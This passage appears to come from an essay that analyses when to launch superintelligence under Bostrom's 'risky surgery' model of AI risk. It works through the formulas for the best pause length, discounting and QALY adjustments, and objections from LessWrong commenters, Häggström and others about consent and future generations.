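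A less obvious form of double counting is to subtract a benefit that the risk forecast already includes. McAleese points out that the philosopher Toby Ord, in estimating a 10% risk from AI this century, already assumed that people would make a serious effort to reduce it. An analyst who starts from that 10% and then subtracts the benefit of the expected safety research has counted the research twice. If the forecaster also expected governments to slow AI down, subtracting the benefit of a pause would count that twice too.

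## Bostrom's model of superintelligence as risky surgery

The example leaves out the benefits people expect from advanced AI, which a pause would also postpone. In the working paper that supplied the example's 40 years, Bostrom argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might cure every disease and reverse ageing. About 170,000 people die every day, and a pause would lead to the deaths of those whom an earlier cure would have saved.

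Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering bypass surgery, where ageing is the disease and launching superintelligence is the operation. The surgery could kill the patient at once, but without it they will probably die within months. Waiting for a better surgeon would make the surgery safer, if the patient lives long enough to have it. Other writers had compared a launch to Russian roulette, which Bostrom thinks is misleading because someone who declines to play is safe, while people who decline superintelligence still die of old age.

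### The 97% figure

Suppose people have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 years if a launch succeeds. The second number comes from healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, whose risk of dying is about 0.07% a year. If medicine kept everyone's risk at that level, people would live for another 1 ÷ 0.0007, or about 1,400 years, on average. A launch that kills everyone with probability x then raises life expectancy if:

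(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below 97%. If success gave people only 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33%.

Bostrom does not claim that a 97% risk is acceptable. He told a reader on LessWrong, an online forum where people often discuss AI risk, that this reading could be "highly misleading", because the calculation leaves out how the gains are shared and whether people value later years less. At a 97% risk, the launch would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to only 42, and would almost certainly kill everyone.

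The reader had pointed out that killing 97% of people for certain, so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, would give the same average. Bostrom answered that killing people by lottery may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that the lottery would leave some people with vastly longer lives than others. The reader thought the risky launch was worse because a failure would leave nobody to have children. That view is reasonable, but it relies on caring about future generations, whom the model leaves out.

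### How long to wait

If safety research lowers the risk every year, the best time to launch may be after some delay. Let p₀ be the risk of an immediate launch, and g the share of the remaining risk that research removes each year. The formula uses the equivalent continuous rate, r = −ln(1 − g). People die at a yearly rate of m₀ = 1/40, or 2.5%, before the launch and m₁ = 1/1,400 after a successful one.

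By year t, the risk has fallen to p = p₀ × e^(−r × t). Launching then gives each person an average of:

(1 − e^(−m₀ × t)) ÷ m₀ + e^(−m₀ × t) × (1 − p) ÷ m₁

The first part is the time people live before the launch. The second is the chance of surviving until the launch, times the chance that it succeeds, times 1,400 years. Differentiating this shows that waiting a little longer pays as long as:

r × p + m₁ > m₀ × (1 − p)

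On the left is the yearly fall in the risk of catastrophe, plus a small amount for the time people live while waiting. On the right is the share of people who die each year and would have benefited from a successful launch. The two sides are equal at the best launch time:

t* = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p₀ × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

If the risk starts at 20% and falls by 20% a year, r is 0.223 and the best wait is:

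(1 ÷ 0.223) × ln[0.2 × 0.248 ÷ 0.0243] = 3.2 years

By then the risk is just under 10%. In the first year, research lowers the risk by 4 percentage points, from 20% to 16%, while 2.5% of people die. With an initial risk of 5%, a year of research would remove only 1 point. The formula then gives a negative number, so launching immediately is best.

Without safety progress (r = 0), waiting lengthens lives only if the risk is above 1 − m₁ ÷ m₀, which is again 97%. Above that level, people live longest if nobody ever launches. The table gives the best wait for other cases.

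| Yearly fall in risk | Initial risk 5% | Initial risk 20% | Initial risk 50% | Initial risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 20% | none | 3.2 years | 7.3 years | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Waits are short when research is very fast, because it soon removes most of the risk. When research is very slow, waiting achieves little, so waits are also short unless the risk is high.

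The formula probably overstates how many people would die during a short wait. A constant death rate has to be 2.5% a year for people to have 40 years left on average, but most people alive today are young and will die decades from now. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is only 0.8% of the world's population. At that rate, the best wait for a 20% risk that falls by 20% a year rises from 3.2 years to about eight, and a 5% risk justifies waiting about two years. Today's population would die at a higher rate as it aged, so the 0.8% rate is less accurate for longer waits.

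### Discounting, quality of life and the value of later years

Bostrom also includes several ideas from health economics. The table adds three of them, one at a time, to the case of a 20% risk falling by 20% a year. It uses his formulas and his 2.5% death rate.

| Assumptions | Best wait | Highest risk at which launching now beats never launching |
|---|---|---|
| All years count equally | 3.2 years | 97% |
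| Add a 3% discount rate | 3.7 years | 44% |
| Also make life after success twice as good | 1.5 years | 72% |
| Also make each further QALY count for less | 2.7 years | 61% |

Discounting at 3% makes the biggest difference to the last column. It reduces the value of the 1,400 years to 32.6 and of the 40 years to 18.2, so a successful launch less than doubles the value of a person's remaining life. But 3% is high for a rate that Bostrom intends to reflect only impatience, since the model already includes the risk of dying. The Treasury allows just 0.5 percentage points for impatience. At 0.5%, launching now would be better than never launching at any risk up to 81%.

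Making life after success twice as good favours an earlier launch, because people who wait spend longer at the lower quality. But even if life after success were infinitely good, the best wait in this case would be nearly three weeks, since a failed launch would deprive people of that life. A doubling is also far more than NICE's quality weights could measure, since perfect health would raise a weight of 0.84 by only 19%. The rest of the doubling would have to come from things like wealth and freedom from work.

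The last row assumes that the more life people already expect, the less they value a further year. Bostrom values a total of x QALYs at x^(1 − 0.26), or x^0.74. The 0.26 measures curvature, and at zero every QALY would count equally. It comes from health economists' estimates of how people value length of life, which put the exponent, here 0.74, between about 0.65 and 0.85.

With an exponent of 0.74, doubling a person's remaining QALYs makes them 1.67 times as valuable. That person should accept a gamble that either doubles their remaining life or kills them immediately if the chance of doubling is at least 60%. Bostrom says few people would accept the gamble at 50%. Many would surely refuse at 60% too, and perhaps at 90%, so the curve may understate how cautious people are about risking their lives.

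The same curve can replace the assumption, made in the first section, that the first extra year is worth the same as the thirty-eighth. The delay's credit is then:

(2.5^0.74 − 1.5^0.74) ÷ (40^0.74 − 1.5^0.74) = 4.4%

Exponents of 0.85 and 0.65 give 3.6% and 5.3%. Diminishing value therefore raises the credit above 2.6%, but leaves it far below half.

### Priority to the worse off

Giving extra weight to the worse off would usually mean launching sooner. Old and sick people may not live long enough to benefit from a later launch, and people with a poor quality of life have less to lose if it fails. In the basic formula, with risk falling by 20% a year, someone with five years left would want an immediate launch at any risk below 47%. A healthy 20-year-old already has the death rate Bostrom expects after success, so if only length of life mattered, they would lose nothing by waiting until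 their own rate began to rise.

Which of them is worse off depends on the measure used. A fair innings view favours the 20-year-old. Bostrom considers a related view, that a life is full at about seventy and gains little from further years, and accepts that the best wait would then be much longer. He rejects this view because people may dislike the illness and loneliness of old age rather than age itself, and rejuvenation would remove much of that illness and loneliness. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

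### A short pause late in development

Safety researchers may progress faster once they have the finished system to study. One version of Bostrom's model assumes that they then reduce the risk at a rate of 70% a year for about four months, 25% for the next year, 5% for the next five years and 2% from then on. If the system will be ready in five years and the risk falls by 5% a year until then, the best pause before launch is 3.6 months for a risk today of 5%, 9.4 months for 20% and 1.3 years for 50%.

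If people could also speed up development, the best course in the model's 20% case would be to build the system immediately, pause for 1.3 years and then launch it, 3.7 years earlier than planned. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

The result depends on the assumption that progress is rapid at the start of the pause. Gan's model, in which the systems in use grow more dangerous, generally favours pausing early. Bostrom's late pause would come before wide deployment, so it makes most sense if developers can safely control a finished system while they study it.

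A pause also gives developers time to test the system. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 to 5.05 years and lowers the risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, it shortens the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raises the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%, because people launch sooner when a system passes. In both scenarios, testing is better on balance than launching on a fixed date.

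Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. If it comes too early, people may refuse to pause again when it would help more. Work may move to less scrupulous developers or to the military. Computing power may keep growing during the pause, making progress more sudden when it ends. A temporary ban may also become permanent. One LessWrong commenter replied that these mostly describe pauses that fail. That is true, but a funder has to allow for failure. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

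### AI and asteroids

In an online discussion about pausing AI, one commenter argued that a pause would be worthwhile even if it only delayed the catastrophe by five years. If AI would otherwise kill everyone in ten years, the delay would give the commenter 50% more time. For someone with 40 years of normal life ahead, prevention would add 30 years, so the delay would be worth 5 ÷ 30, or 17%, as much.

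The reply was that this holds for an asteroid but not for AI. An asteroid does no good when it arrives, so people lose nothing if it comes later. Advanced AI might extend lives, and some people would die while waiting for it. The reply is correct if the launch might succeed, but the first commenter was describing a future in which AI kills everyone, so a delay would not postpone any cure.

Another participant thought that common-sense concern for people alive today would still mean delaying indefinitely if the launch would kill more than a certain share of them on average, and guessed that this share was between 5% and 20%. That is far more cautious than the limits of 44% to 97% in the table above.

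Matthew Barnett, who favours faster AI development, argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of living people by delaying medical progress. Another commenter on Bostrom's post objected that losing a future benefit is not the same as being harmed. Barnett answered that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head does harm the patient. The distinction may affect who is to blame, but it doesn't change a count of QALYs. NICE, for instance, counts the benefits other patients lose when it approves a drug.

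Both sides of Barnett's argument can be counted in lives. A year's delay loses up to 62 million lives, if a successful launch would have saved everyone who dies in that year. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 80 million lives on average. A year's delay therefore saves more lives than it loses if it lowers the risk by at least 0.8 percentage points, and a smaller reduction is enough if the launch might fail anyway.

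McAleese's low estimate is that a year of safety research lowers a 50% risk by one percentage point. That reduction would justify a year's delay at the current death rate, but not at the 2.5% rate in Bostrom's formula. Barnett acknowledges that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low.

### Would everyone get the cure?

Several LessWrong commenters doubted the assumed medical gains, and some called the 1,400-year lifespan arbitrary. Bostrom agreed that it was somewhat arbitrary, but replied that even a billion-year lifespan would not make immediate launch best in every case once the model includes discounting and diminishing value. At a 3% discount rate, a billion-year lifespan is worth 33.3 discounted years, barely more than the 32.6 for 1,400 years.

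A more serious objection is that only the rich might get the treatments. If 3,000 billionaires lived for 1,400 years and nobody else benefited, average life expectancy would rise by less than five hours. Bostrom discusses how the best timing differs between old and young people and between rich and poor, but leaves aside who would receive the benefits.

Medicine might also slow ageing without superintelligence, and Bostrom accepts that this could justify a much longer wait. If people expected ageing to slow by 90% within five years, for example, it might make sense to launch superintelligence in 50 years, since most of them would still be alive. One commenter complained that Bostrom never estimates how likely such a slowdown is. Bostrom replied, without giving a probability, that progress against ageing has been slow so far, though AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

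Other critics worried about outcomes worse than death, such as a few powerful people using AI to enslave everyone else. QALYs can give such outcomes negative weights, but the model uses only positive ones.

### Preferences and consent

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that QALYs leave out things people care about, such as their children having happy lives, the world not ending, and perhaps living in a world they understand. Bostrom agreed that people care about such things. He thinks concern for children favours waiting while concern for elderly parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. He thinks the desire for the world not to end belongs in a separate analysis of the risk to humanity's future, which he has not done.

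That is a large omission, because even a modest concern for future generations changes the results. One commenter reran the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their own life expectancy to make a launch safer for those who come later. With an initial risk of 20% falling by 10% a year, the best wait rose from eight months to 11 years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from 19% to about 6%.

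*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) had earlier found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity, and that people concerned only with their own survival should accept a higher risk. Spreading better safety techniques therefore might not always lower the risk, since selfish developers could use them to launch sooner.

The mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, makes similar objections about preferences and future generations, and adds that Bostrom's paper does not mention consent. He thinks developers should have the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population before launching superintelligence. This objection is especially strong against the surgery comparison, because a heart patient can refuse an operation, while a launch would affect all eight billion people, including those who had refused.

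Bostrom had told Kulveit that an analysis of the trade-offs can inform a decision no matter who makes it. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not explain why anyone should be able to impose the result.

Häggström and Kulveit suspect that readers will remember the case for speed and forget the disclaimers. Bostrom conceded that this was plausible but defended working out what one moral view implies, even if he would not adopt that view on its own.

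### Waiting that never ends

A LessWrong commenter asked whether following the model could mean waiting forever. If the best wait is three years when calculated today, people who repeat the calculation next year will also have 40 years left on average, and the best wait might again be three years.

This does not happen in the basic model, because the risk falls while people wait. In the case above, the initial risk of 20% justifies waiting 3.2 years. After one year the risk is 16%, and the formula gives a further wait of 2.2 years. The wait would keep being extended only if the expected safety progress did not happen.

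Bostrom notes that people might still keep postponing the launch. They may put off an immediate danger each time it approaches. Or the people in charge may always be too young and healthy to be in a hurry, because others replace them by the time they are old enough to want the cure.

### When a delay costs no cures

The example assumes that the catastrophe has no upside, which is fair because it also assumes the catastrophe is certain. If the launch will definitely kill everyone, a delay prevents no cures and gives each person a full extra year of life.

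The assumption becomes less fair as the chance of success rises. For a one-year delay that does nothing to improve safety, the gain per person without discounting is roughly:

1 − d × (1 − p) × 1,400

Here d is the share of people who die during the year and p is the chance that the launch kills everyone. The last column of the table discounts later years at 3%.

| Chance that the launch kills everyone | Years gained, 2.5% die each year | Years gained, 0.8% die each year | Years gained, 0.8% die each year, discounted |
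|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | −2.5 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| 50% | −16.5 | −4.4 | 0.4 |
| 10% | −30.5 | −8.8 | −0.1 |

At the current death rate, the delay breaks even at a risk of about 91% without discounting and 19% with it. At a discount rate of 0.5%, the break-even risk is about 55%. People who agree about the danger from AI but use different discount rates can therefore disagree about whether a pure delay does any good.

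In the severity section, which also considered a 10% risk, the delay counted as a gain of about a tenth of a year per person. On Bostrom's medical assumptions, the delay would be a loss of almost nine years per person without discounting. At that risk and the current death rate, launching would break even if a successful launch gave people an average of only about 140 years of life.

A pause might also leave most medical progress unaffected. If governments stopped companies from building more powerful general systems but allowed AI for drug discovery to continue, patients would lose only the cures that needed the more powerful systems. The delay would then do less harm than the table suggests.

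The possible cure also changes the value of prevention. A permanent ban on superintelligence would give people their normal 40 years, but making superintelligence safe might give them 1,400. Without discounting, the one-year delay in the example is worth 2.6% as much as the ban and only 0.07% as much as a safe launch. At a 3% discount rate, the figures are 4.3% and 3.0%.
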